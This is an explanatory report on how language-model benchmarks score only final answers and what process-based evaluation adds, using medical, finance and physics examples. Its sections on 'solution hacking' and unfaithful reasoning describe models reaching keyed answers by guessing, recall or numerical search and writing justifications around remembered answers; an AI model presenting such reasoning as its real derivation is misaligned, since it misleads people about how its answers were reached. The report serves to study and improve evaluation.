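# Final-answer accuracy and process-based evaluation of language models in professional work

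## How final-answer benchmarks work and what their scores are taken to show

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text in reply to text. Companies now use these models for accounts, contracts, diagnoses and engineering calculations, and they need to know how well a model does this work before they rely on it. The usual way to measure this is with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Most widely used benchmarks score only the model's final answer, such as the option it picks or the number it arrives at, by comparing it with an answer key. Final-answer accuracy is the share of questions on which that answer matches the key, regardless of what came before it.

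Language models usually write out a series of steps before giving a final answer. These steps are the model's written reasoning, and they may or may not be what produced the answer. Process-based evaluation is any scoring that looks at the steps, either as well as the answer or instead of it. It costs more than final-answer scoring and has its own problems, so it matters how much a final-answer score already establishes.

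Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into four parts: the phenomenon its designers want to measure, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim the designers make based on the score. In GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key.

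### Scoring a final answer

The simplest example comes from medicine. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built the benchmark MedQA from medical board examinations in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. One question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex on a recent trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, and a urine culture is negative. The model has to choose the most likely cause from four options: *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. The answer key gives chlamydia. A scoring program compares only the chosen letter with the key, so answering "A" with no explanation gets the same mark as a careful page that rules out the other three options, and a random guess gets that mark one time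 in four.

For a calculation, take an example from Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, a set of 8,281 questions that eleven finance professionals wrote about company earnings reports. The question is how the number of shares vested at the company Garmin changed from 2005 to 2006. (Shares or options vest when an employee's right to them becomes unconditional.) The report excerpt does not give the number directly. Its text puts the total fair value of shares vested at $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, and a table puts the average fair value of an option at $20.01 and $9.48. The benchmark's reference solution, meaning a worked solution with its intermediate steps, has three operations:

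- 9,413 ÷ 20.01 ≈ 470.4
- 8,249 ÷ 9.48 ≈ 870.1
- 470.4 − 870.1 ≈ −399.7

The scorer needs a rule for what counts as a match. The strictest is exact match, which compares the characters of the two answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact match for at least part of the score, and 40.7% used nothing else. It works well for letters and whole numbers, but in this example it would reject a response of −400, which most accountants would accept.

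Numerical tolerance deals with that. *FINCHAIN* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), a later finance benchmark, accepts any answer that differs from the key by no more than 5% of the key's value. The threshold comes from auditing practice, where deviations below 5% of a base such as earnings generally count as immaterial. Under this rule, any answer between about −419.7 and −379.7 would pass on the Garmin question. The rule correctly accepts rounding differences, but it would also accept −413.2, the result a model gets if it misreads 9,413 as 9,143.

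Algebraic answers need a test of symbolic equivalence, because the same answer can be written in different forms, such as n(n+1)/2 and n²/2 + n/2. Some checkers apply hand-written rules of algebra, and others have a second language model compare the answers. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) includes a grading prompt for the second kind of checker. The prompt gives this same pair of formulas as an example and instructs the grading model to consider the final result and ignore the steps.

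Automatic checkers can misjudge final answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on mathematical answers. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But on average the checkers rejected about 14% of correct responses, such as those that gave 0.5π for 90° or "180 minutes" for "3 hours", and they rejected more correct responses as the models under test got stronger. Language models used as checkers correctly accepted many of these answers, though some also accepted garbled text or empty characters. Developers use the same kinds of checker to reward models during training, so a checker's mistakes can affect what a model learns as well as its benchmark score.

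Still, the method is attractive because it requires experts only to create the answer key, not to grade responses. Chen and colleagues paid their professionals about $2 a question, or about $16,500 for all of FinQA, and collected the dataset in about eight weeks. Anyone can now score any number of models against it for little more than the cost of running them, and two laboratories that apply the same rule to the same responses get the same score. Jin and colleagues needed even less effort, since their questions and answer keys were already free online. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the method as "simple, objective, and comparable", but calls the final answer a weak proxy for the process behind it.

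### From a matching answer to competence at the job

A hospital cares about a high score on MedQA, a multiple-choice test, only because the score seems to show that the model would be competent at clinical work. Reaching that conclusion takes two inferences, each of which rests on an assumption. The first is from correct answers to sound medical reasoning, and the second is from sound reasoning to clinical competence.

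Treating a matching answer as evidence of sound reasoning assumes that the model would seldom reach the key any other way. But a model can also guess, remember the question from its training text, pick up a cue in the wording, or make two errors that cancel. In the chlamydia question, it might need only the words "unprotected sex" and "pain with urination" to answer correctly, without using the laboratory results. How safe the assumption is depends a good deal on the format. A model has almost no chance of guessing −399.7, but a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly among four options. *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks* reports that the scores of 21 models fell by 10 to 45 points when the models also had to justify their choices. Final-answer scores can also miss good reasoning. As *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) points out, a model can follow an almost correct chain of reasoning to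 a wrong answer, and it then gets no credit.

Chen and colleagues, who built FinQA, wrote that scoring by the result overestimates performance because a model sometimes reaches the right number by chance. So they added a second score, which checks whether the model's sequence of operations is mathematically equivalent to the one in the key. This score underestimates performance, since some questions have more than one correct sequence. Two outside finance professionals who answered 200 of the questions averaged 91.2% on results and 87.5% on operations. Some of that gap is presumably due to correct solutions that differed from the key.

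A less visible assumption is that the questions are a fair sample of the field. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on it therefore does not predict success with awkward numbers.

The last step, to competence at the job, assumes that the job consists of the kind of tasks on the test, and that test scores track job performance in models as they do in people. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) dispute this assumption in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*. Examiners have refined medical licensing exams over decades by observing human candidates, and the exams serve as a proxy for a person's readiness to practise. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to think the exams are also a proxy for a language model's readiness. A student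 who can diagnose the man back from Cancun can very likely also get him to mention the trip. The exam question includes the trip, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a model could have elicited that fact.

Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to test for things they can't measure directly, like intelligence or depression. On one influential account, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, validity belongs to an interpretation of the score, not to the test itself. This view seems more useful because the same MedQA score could be good evidence that a model can apply textbook medicine to written cases but poor evidence that it can look after patients.

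Good evidence for each step separately is not necessarily good evidence for the whole chain. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a hypothetical example from law. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant materials. Separately, lawyers reviewing a research tool's drafts catch 99% of its invented citations. Both findings can be true while one memo in five goes out with a substantive defect because the tool left out a controlling case. The benchmark didn't test whether the model could find the case, and the reviewers checked only for invented citations.

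### What professional work adds

The gap between an answer and its justification matters more in professional work than in a school quiz, partly because professionals often owe somebody the justification. Auditors are the clearest example. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets their rules. Its *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on December 15, 2026, requires a written record of the basis for an auditor's conclusions. The record must let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. It must also include significant findings that contradict the final conclusion. An oral explanation alone cannot fill gaps in the record. An auditor who reached the right figure but could not show how would breach the standard.

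Medicine has a related rule for software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US drug and device regulator, explains four conditions that a program advising clinicians must meet to avoid being legally defined as a medical device. One is that the maker intends clinicians to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation. A program that gave only the letter of a multiple-choice answer would be unlikely to meet this condition.

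Many professional questions also have several defensible answers, which a key with one entry cannot represent. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, note that there is often more than one defensible plan for managing a patient. The script concordance test, used in medical education, allows for some of this. Examinees judge how far a new piece of information changes the plausibility of a hypothesis, and their responses are compared with the judgments of a panel of experts. Even the Garmin calculation is open to dispute. Companies usually grant options some years before they vest, so an accountant could fairly object that dividing the value vested in 2006 by the value of options granted in 2006 gives a rough estimate at best. A model that raised this objection and gave no figure would score zero.

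The harm an error does depends on how it arose. Misreading one digit spoils one figure, while misapplying the rules on vesting causes errors in every report a model handles, even though the two mistakes can produce equally wrong numbers. Auditors already track the causes of errors. Under AS 1215, a firm that relies on work by its other offices or by other auditors must obtain a schedule of the misstatements they accumulated, with the nature and cause of each. *FinDeepIndicator* (2026), a benchmark in which a system builds financial indicators from scratch, scores formula choice, data collection and calculation separately, so an evaluator can see where a wrong result came from.

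The cause of a defect also affects whether reviewers notice it. In another of Reynolds's examples, reviewers catch 90% of the defects in the combined drafts of several systems. The systems with high benchmark scores fail mostly by leaving out an authority, which nothing in the draft reveals, while the weaker ones fail mostly by inventing a citation, which any reviewer catches. The 90% figure therefore overstates how well review works for the high-scoring systems, which are the ones a buyer relying on scores would choose.

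### Three questions about the steps

An evaluation can examine a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Critique of impure reason* (Sim and Chen, 2025), a review of medical language models, compares the two approaches. Conclusion-based evaluation checks only the final answer. It is fast and reproducible, but in Sim and Chen's view it gives only high-level insight. Rationale-based evaluation judges whether the chain of reasoning is valid, coherent and complete. A clinician with a scoring guide can do this, as can an automatic comparison with a reference chain or a second language model. Sim and Chen consider clinicians' reviews the most informative, but slow and hard to scale.

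The researchers hope to learn about a model's "reasoning behaviour", meaning the flow of logic that leads to a conclusion. A written rationale does not necessarily show that logic. They cite a study in which clinicians found responses whose reasoning supported one option while the model selected another. Discussions of "good reasoning" tend to conflate three questions that are better kept separate.

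An evaluator can check whether the steps are correct by reading them. On the Garmin question, the response should use the right four figures, divide and subtract in the right order, and get the arithmetic right. An answer that matches the key but has flawed or missing reasoning is an unsupported correct answer.

A model's written steps may not be what produced its answer. Suppose the Garmin question and its answer were in the model's training text. The model might write three correct lines and then give −399.7 from memory. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, and an evaluator cannot establish it by reading the reasoning. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) states that its scores for reasoning quality do not show what caused an answer. To find that out, an evaluator has to alter the evidence or the reasoning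 and observe whether the answer changes with it.

Even when a model's steps are correct and really did produce its answer, its method may fail on another case. The Garmin table has only one row in dollars, so a model that picks its divisor by looking for dollar signs will choose the right row, write the right steps and get the right result. The same method will fail on a report with two rows in dollars. The model that misread 9,413 got one step wrong, but its method would work on the next case.

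## Right answers from wrong reasoning, and wrong answers from sound reasoning

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives some idea of how often final-answer scoring misjudges a model's reasoning. A model made three attempts at each of 160 puzzles, which require working out a rule from a few examples. A second model graded only the written reasoning. In 38% of the 480 attempts, either the answer was right but the reasoning was flawed, or the answer was wrong but the understanding was sound.

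### Routes to an unsupported correct answer

The effect of guessing is the easiest to quantify. A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and picks at random on the other 40 will get about 10 of those right. It will score about 70%, and about one in seven of its correct answers will be a guess. The usual correction subtracts the 25% expected from pure guessing and divides by the remaining 75%, which brings 70% back to 60%. But this works only if the model guesses at random among all four options. If it can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions, it will get about 20 of them right and score 80%, which the correction lowers only to 73%.

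Open-ended questions can leave room for a guess too. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues studied solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions, in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026). Part of one question, about a model of the violin, is whether a certain resonance frequency goes up or down when a player puts a mute on the bridge. The language model answered "down" because an amplitude decreases. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's extra mass lowers the frequency.

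A model can also reach the right answer by recalling it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model got stuck analysing the tension, wrote that it remembered the shape was a parabola ("I've seen this"), which is correct, and added two lines of justification.

Errors can also cancel. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives an example in which a model has to find 15% of 80. It multiplies 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16, so its final answer is correct. Presumably the model had 12 from the start and wrote steps around it, since it is hard to believe that the two errors cancelled by luck. Cancelling by luck is more likely when the answer is coarse, such as a count. In another question that Yeadon and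 colleagues used, the model had to count the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. It wrongly claimed that two of the values were identical, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

A model can also search for the answer numerically. In an example from Ren and colleagues, the task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied runs of primes until one matched. A model can also guess a formula and check it on small cases. When asked for the longest tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle, a model asserted that the maximum for 2m points is 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and applied it to 1,038 points. It gave no argument that a longer tour is impossible.

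### Solution hacking

Ren and colleagues call such methods solution hacking. On their definition, a solution is a hack if its answer matches the key but, at an essential step, it replaces the ability that the problem targets with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate method. They apply the definition through three tests:

- Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem sets out to test? Guessing an incidental value is not enough.
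- Does the shortcut bypass the targeted ability? A valid method that merely differs from the reference solution is not a hack.
- Does the reasoning establish the answer independently, or only show that a candidate fits some of the conditions?

Trying a candidate answer and checking it can pass or fail these tests. In one chemistry problem, the model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the sulfate is 81% metal, and stopped without computing the figures for the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so this is a hack. In a similar problem, a model first derived an equation linking the masses, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the other candidates, so this solution is clean.

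To see how common hacks are, Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, written by three models. They deliberately included a high share of solutions that an earlier automatic checker had flagged (107 of the 300) so that there would be enough hacks to study, which means the sample was not random. Twenty-one experts with PhDs labelled the solutions as hacks or clean, one expert per solution. They judged 35.2% to be hacks, from 26.5% in physics, the lowest rate, to 45.9% in mathematics, the highest.

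They used these labels to tune a detector in which three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) read a problem and a solution without the answer key and decide by majority vote whether the solution is a hack. When one of the three wrote the solution, only the other two judge it, and both must call it a hack for the detector to flag it. The detector agreed with the experts on about 75% of the labelled solutions.

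The detector flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE. These are shares of all solutions, including those with wrong answers, even though a hack by definition has a right answer. The share of answers marked correct that were hacks is more relevant to interpreting a benchmark score. Across eleven models, it ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older model used as a weak reference.

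Derivation-adjusted accuracy counts only correct answers that are not hacks. GPT-5.5's final-answer accuracy was 48.1%, and 21.0% of its correct answers were hacks, so its derivation-adjusted accuracy is 48.1% × (1 − 0.21) = 38.0%.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Correct answers that were hacks | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
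| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads on accuracy but falls behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro after the adjustment. This reordering is tentative because the gaps are a few points, the detector is often wrong, and Gemini, as one of the three judges, is flagged only when the other two agree.

Factors other than difficulty also affect the hack rate. The rate was 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and 42% on the mathematics questions in HLE. PHYBench asks for symbolic formulas, which are harder to search for than whole numbers. Hack rates were also mostly lower in newer versions of a model. The rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT, but for Claude Opus it went back up from 20.4% in version 4.7 to 35.2% in version 4.8.

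### Forbidding the shortcuts

Ren and colleagues then tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a set of competition and HLE problems, using four versions of instructions that forbade shortcuts. The strictest version required the model to name the principle and derivation it would use before it started. Afterwards, the model had to label each key step as derived or guessed, and write a set phrase instead of an answer if any step was a guess. In a milder version, the researchers told the models that only answers that followed necessarily from the reasoning would earn credit, and allowed exhaustive search where that was the intended method.

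| Instruction | Accuracy | Hack rate | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Milder | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Strictest | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

Derivation-adjusted accuracy stayed about level when shortcuts were forbidden. The researchers take this to mean that most of the lost score never reflected real ability, since the adjusted accuracy would have risen if the models had been able to derive the answers they had hacked.

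Subtracting the columns gives a more mixed result. Under the strictest instruction, hacked correct answers fell by 4.8 points, from 6.8% of the total to 2.0%, but clean correct answers also fell by 3.4 points, so about two fifths of the lost accuracy came from answers that the detector had classed as clean. The milder instruction reduced hacked answers by 2.1 points without reducing clean ones. A model may also abstain on a problem when it could have derived the solution, so the experiment cannot show that it lacked the ability. On competition mathematics, one version of the instruction raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that models had been taking some unnecessary shortcuts.

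Most of the abstentions replaced wrong answers. Under the strictest instruction, wrong answers fell from 58.5% of the total to 44.2%. This may be the experiment's most useful result for a firm that uses a model, since a blank usually does less harm than a wrong number.

### Whether the hack rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their hack rates as lower bounds because the detector under-counted hacks on the labelled solutions. It missed 40 of the 103 hacks (39%) and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions (17%), which gave a hack rate of 32.4%, compared with the experts' 35.2%.

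But whether misses outnumber false alarms depends on how many hacks there are to miss. Take 100 solutions of which 20 are hacks. With the same error rates, the detector would catch about 12 of the hacks and wrongly flag about 13 of the 80 clean solutions. It would report a rate of about 26%, which is too high. If h is the true hack rate, the two kinds of error balance when

0.39 × h = 0.17 × (1 − h), which gives h ≈ 0.30.

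The detector would therefore overstate rates below about 30%. The reported share of credited answers that were hacks is below 30% for ten of the eleven models.

The false-alarm rate can't be 17% everywhere, because the detector flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to easy problems. Those solutions are presumably short and tidy, so the rate on hard problems could still be well above 2.2%. The labelled pool also held an unusually large share of solutions that the earlier checker had flagged as suspicious, so it over-represented both clean solutions that resemble hacks and hacks that are easy to spot. On ordinary solutions, the detector probably raises fewer false alarms and misses more hacks than it did on the pool.

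Ren and colleagues also corrected for the enriched pool. For the earlier checker, they calculated how often experts confirmed a flag and how often experts found a hack in an unflagged solution, then applied both rates to all solutions by the three models in the pool. The estimated hack rates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. This is the best support for the lower-bound claim, but it covers only three models, includes their incorrect solutions as well as their correct ones, and relies on one expert's opinion of each solution. The claim seems likely for overall hack rates on hard problems, but it remains unproven for the range of 8.2% to 44.1%, which is what bears on benchmark scores.

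### What counts as flawed

Other researchers have reported very different figures for how often correct answers rest on bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems. The models got 117 right. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of those, and in none of the 13 correct answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The standard required every step to follow logically from the problem and the steps before it, so a gap in a true argument counted as a flaw. That standard is reasonable for a contest that marks proofs but would be harsh for most office work.

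Advani tested three small models, which can run on a laptop, on school mathematics, general-knowledge and science questions. Three larger models scored each step as 1 (correct), 0.5 (partly flawed) or 0 (wrong), and a solution counted as flawed if its average score fell below 0.8. By this rule, 50% to 69% of the correct answers had flawed solutions, depending on the model. The rule is stricter on short solutions than on long ones. With one wrong step and the rest correct, a four-step solution averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution averages 0.8 and passes, even if the answer depends on the wrong step.

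Yeadon and colleagues found the other extreme when they labelled 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from HLE. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained at least one false step. In eight of these, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it. In seven it was in a side remark, and in seven more it was a slip in calculation or algebra that did not change the answer. Only two of the 24, on the violin and spectrum questions described earlier, lacked a valid argument for the answer.

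| Study | A correct answer counts as flawed if | Who decided | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | a false step breaks the argument for the answer | physicists and models, with disputes settled by the lead author | 1.3% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | any step makes a false claim | the same | 15.6% |
| Ren and colleagues | a shortcut replaces the step that the problem targets | three models, tuned on expert labels | 8.2% to 44.1% |
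| Guo and colleagues | any step fails to follow from what came before | mathematics graduate students | 50.4% |
| Advani | the average step score is below 0.8 | three models | 50.2% to 69.3% |

Some of the spread must come from the models and the problems, since a small model from 2024 makes errors that GPT-5.5 would not. But the definitions alone can reverse the verdict on a solution. The solution to the circle problem asserted a formula, checked three small cases and substituted. Ren and colleagues call it a hack. Guo and colleagues would call it unsound, since nothing before the formula implies it. Yeadon and colleagues would pass it, because their rules don't count a plausible claim without a proof as a false step.

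Definitions of flawed reasoning also differ in the kind of flaw they count, as well as in strictness. Ren and colleagues ran a step-by-step error checker on 226 correct solutions they had already classified as hacks or clean. It found no error in 15% of the hacks but found slips in 53% of the clean solutions. This can happen because a numerical search may skip the derivation without making an error at any step, and genuine derivations often contain harmless mistakes. A reported percentage of correct answers with flawed reasoning therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of flaw the researchers counted.

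### When a shortcut is competence

A good reply to the complaint about shortcuts is that a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer may be a form of competence. The six primes are an example. A whole number factors into primes in only one way, so once the model has found six consecutive primes with the right product, its check proves that no other answer is possible. Ren and colleagues use this as their main example of a hack, but it arguably passes their third test, and a mathematician with a computer might well do the same.

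In some fields, numerical search is the expected method. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. One concerns black holes and leads to differential equations that nobody can solve analytically. The expected solution uses a "shooting" routine, which tries different starting values until the result fits the condition at the far end.

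The definition of solution hacking allows for this, because any method that experts accept for the problem counts as legitimate. In practice, the detector had to infer those methods from the problem's text and was told that the exam expects a principled derivation. The models that wrote the solutions were not told this. Their ordinary prompt asked them only to solve the problem step by step and show their full reasoning.

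For the stronger models, shortcuts also worked about as well as derivations. The published rates imply that Claude Opus 4.7 was right in about 43% of its hacked solutions and 42% of its clean ones, and a client would consider neither rate reliable. For GPT-4.1, the figures are about 7% and 14%. The comparison is rough because the problems where a model takes shortcuts may differ from those where it derives the answer.

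The reply is much weaker for the thallium salt and the elastic rope. Checking the metal content of one compound doesn't rule out the others. Remembering that a rope of zero natural length hangs in a parabola gives the right answer here, but a model that applied the same memory to an ordinary elastic rope would get the shape wrong. Even a crude method seems to support the answer if the model's check rules out the alternatives, as it does with the primes. Otherwise, the score is a poor guide to how the model will do on the next problem.

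### Sound work that gets no credit

Sound steps from true premises can't lead to a wrong answer. So when work that looks sound is marked wrong, either it contains an error or the fault lies with the question, the answer key or the matching rule. Yeadon and colleagues' labels fit this. After they corrected the answer keys for 14 of their 79 questions, all 83 wrong answers contained a false step.

If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, its chance of completing a ten-step problem without error is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. With twenty steps, the chance is 67%. At 99% per step, the chances are 90% and 82%. A final-answer score on long problems therefore makes a model look much less accurate than it is on individual steps, and it turns small differences in per-step accuracy into large differences in score. The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats every error as leading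 to a wrong answer. Of the 107 solutions in which Yeadon and colleagues found a false step, 24 still reached the right answer.

A single error can also lose a model several marks. Chandra and colleagues included a set of linked problems on electronic structure, in which later answers depend on earlier ones. With access to the web, the open model GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in the set and carried it through. This was the main reason it solved only 21 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 without access. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that web search had made the model worse at physics.

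Misreading the question is just as harmful. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a problem that asks for the sum of three symmetry factors. In all four of its attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals (1/48, 1/16 and 1/128) instead of the factors themselves. All the physics was right, but the answer was useless to anyone who needed the sum.

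Ansari and colleagues were mainly interested in failures that were not the model's fault. They had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The physicists attributed only 12 of the failures to the model. In 95 cases the answer was correct but the grading program had rejected it, and in 143 the question or the answer key was defective. Where two reviewers looked at the same question, they agreed 71% of the time, and a third reviewer settled the rest.

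PHYBench scores an answer by how many edits it would take to turn its expression into the one in the answer key. One answer gave the tension in a rope around three balls as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. It scored zero, although the key's expression, √6P/18, is the same quantity.

Some of the faulty keys are plainly impossible. An HLE question about the apparent angles between stars asks for the ratio of 1 − cos θ for two different angles. Neither term can be negative, but the key is −√2. The model answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer found that the key's author had made an arithmetic mistake in the last line. Another question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers three options, but gives no distance, speed or energy. A model that replied that the question couldn't be answered got no credit, though it would have got full marks for guessing 33 nanoseconds.

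Scores rose a great deal after corrections, but for different reasons. For these four benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues dropped the defective questions, having looked for defects only among questions that the model failed. On the physics part of HLE, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116. The number of correct answers fell from about 96 to 91, so nearly all of the increase comes from removing questions. Removing a question with a wrong answer key is fair, but some of the questions that the model passed may have been defective too. On PHYBench, the score rose from 26.5% of 100 questions to 90.2% of 87, or from about 27 correct answers to nearly 80, because the matching rule had been rejecting many good answers. The clearest evidence comes from a benchmark in condensed matter physics, where experts checked all 50 questions, including those the model had passed.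 They repaired 29, dropped one and kept the same grader, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Defects also occur outside physics. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in HLE. They passed 668 as written, revised 1,143, and could not determine whether the other 689 were valid. On the revised benchmark, models scored 7 to 10 points higher overall, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the question or answer key had been wrong. Among the biology and medicine questions that did not pass the first check, 38% had an invalid answer in the key. In engineering, the reviewers could confirm fewer than 30% of the answers and could neither confirm nor refute most of the rest.

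Estimates of the defect rate vary as much as estimates of flawed reasoning do, and for a similar reason. Yeadon and colleagues found a wrong or unphysical answer key in 16 of the 99 HLE physics questions they reviewed closely. Ansari and colleagues found defects in 86 of 202, but they also counted ambiguous wording and missing assumptions. Ren and colleagues found defects in about 3% of their labelled sample, which included HLE, but their experts came across these while judging methods. If the higher figures are closer to the truth, faulty keys add considerable error to both the accuracy and the derivation-adjusted accuracy that Ren and colleagues report for HLE.

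Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that errs on 40% of the questions will disagree with the key on about 43% of them and be right in only 7% of those disagreements. A model that errs on 2% of the questions will disagree with the key on about 7% of them and be right in about 70% of those disagreements, so an answer marked wrong is more likely to reflect an error in the key than an error by the model.

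Chandra and colleagues had roughly this experience with a set of 50 problems, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and its own scripts, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. Its score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the key. When the researchers went back to the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model failed one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. The intended solution depends partly on wordplay in the question.

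The researchers scored only final answers, but the results are still good evidence of sound calculation because the design rules out most ways of getting a correct answer without working it out. The answers were unpublished, so the model could not look them up. When a problem naturally ended in a formula, the researchers supplied values for the quantities and asked for a number, which is hard to guess and avoids disputes about equivalent expressions. Recall still played a part, since the model solved 46 problems without web access, including some that depend on formulas from the research literature, but physicists also remember formulas and apply them correctly to new cases.

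The remaining weakness is that the researchers went back to the experts only when an answer disagreed with the key. If the model and the expert made the same mistake, the answer passed without further review. Some experts had used AI tools to help work out their solutions, which makes a shared mistake a little more likely.

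## Testing reasoning by changing the question

Unpublished problems like those Chandra and colleagues collected take experts a long time to write, so many researchers alter existing questions instead. A model that reasons soundly should keep its answer when an evaluator changes an irrelevant detail and change it when the relevant facts change. A model that remembers the answer or relies on a cue in the wording will often fail one of these tests.

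Being able to test reasoning by changing the question is probably the best argument for keeping final-answer scoring. The evaluator needs an answer key for each version of a question, but nobody has to read the model's steps or decide what counts as a flaw. The table shows five common alterations to the earlier questions about Garmin's shares and the man who returned from Cancun.

| Alteration | Example | What should happen to the answer |
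|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The value of shares vested in 2006 is $10,200 instead of $9,413 | It changes from −399.7 to −360.4 |
| Reworded text | "Pain on urination" becomes "burning when he urinates" | It stays the same |
| Irrelevant addition | The report also gives the number of Garmin's employees | It stays the same |
| Removed evidence | The question leaves out the symptoms and the test results | The model guesses or declines to answer |
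| Replaced option | "None of the other answers" takes the place of chlamydia | It moves to the new option |

### New numbers in old problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *GSM-Symbolic*. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark, into symbolic templates, which are problems written as code. Each template draws new numbers that meet set conditions, for example that a division must come out whole, and computes the answer and every intermediate value. The researchers generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

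Changing only the names in a question had little effect on average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. With both changed, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged 80.7%, compared with 85.0% on the original questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 94.9%, while o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models were replicating steps from their training data rather than reasoning. Some of their figures look like copying errors, since five pairs of models have identical averages and standard deviations on the altered questions.

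Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but both o1-mini and the open model Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On questions with such details, Phi-3-mini scored 18.0%, GPT-4o 63.1% and o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, 77.4%.

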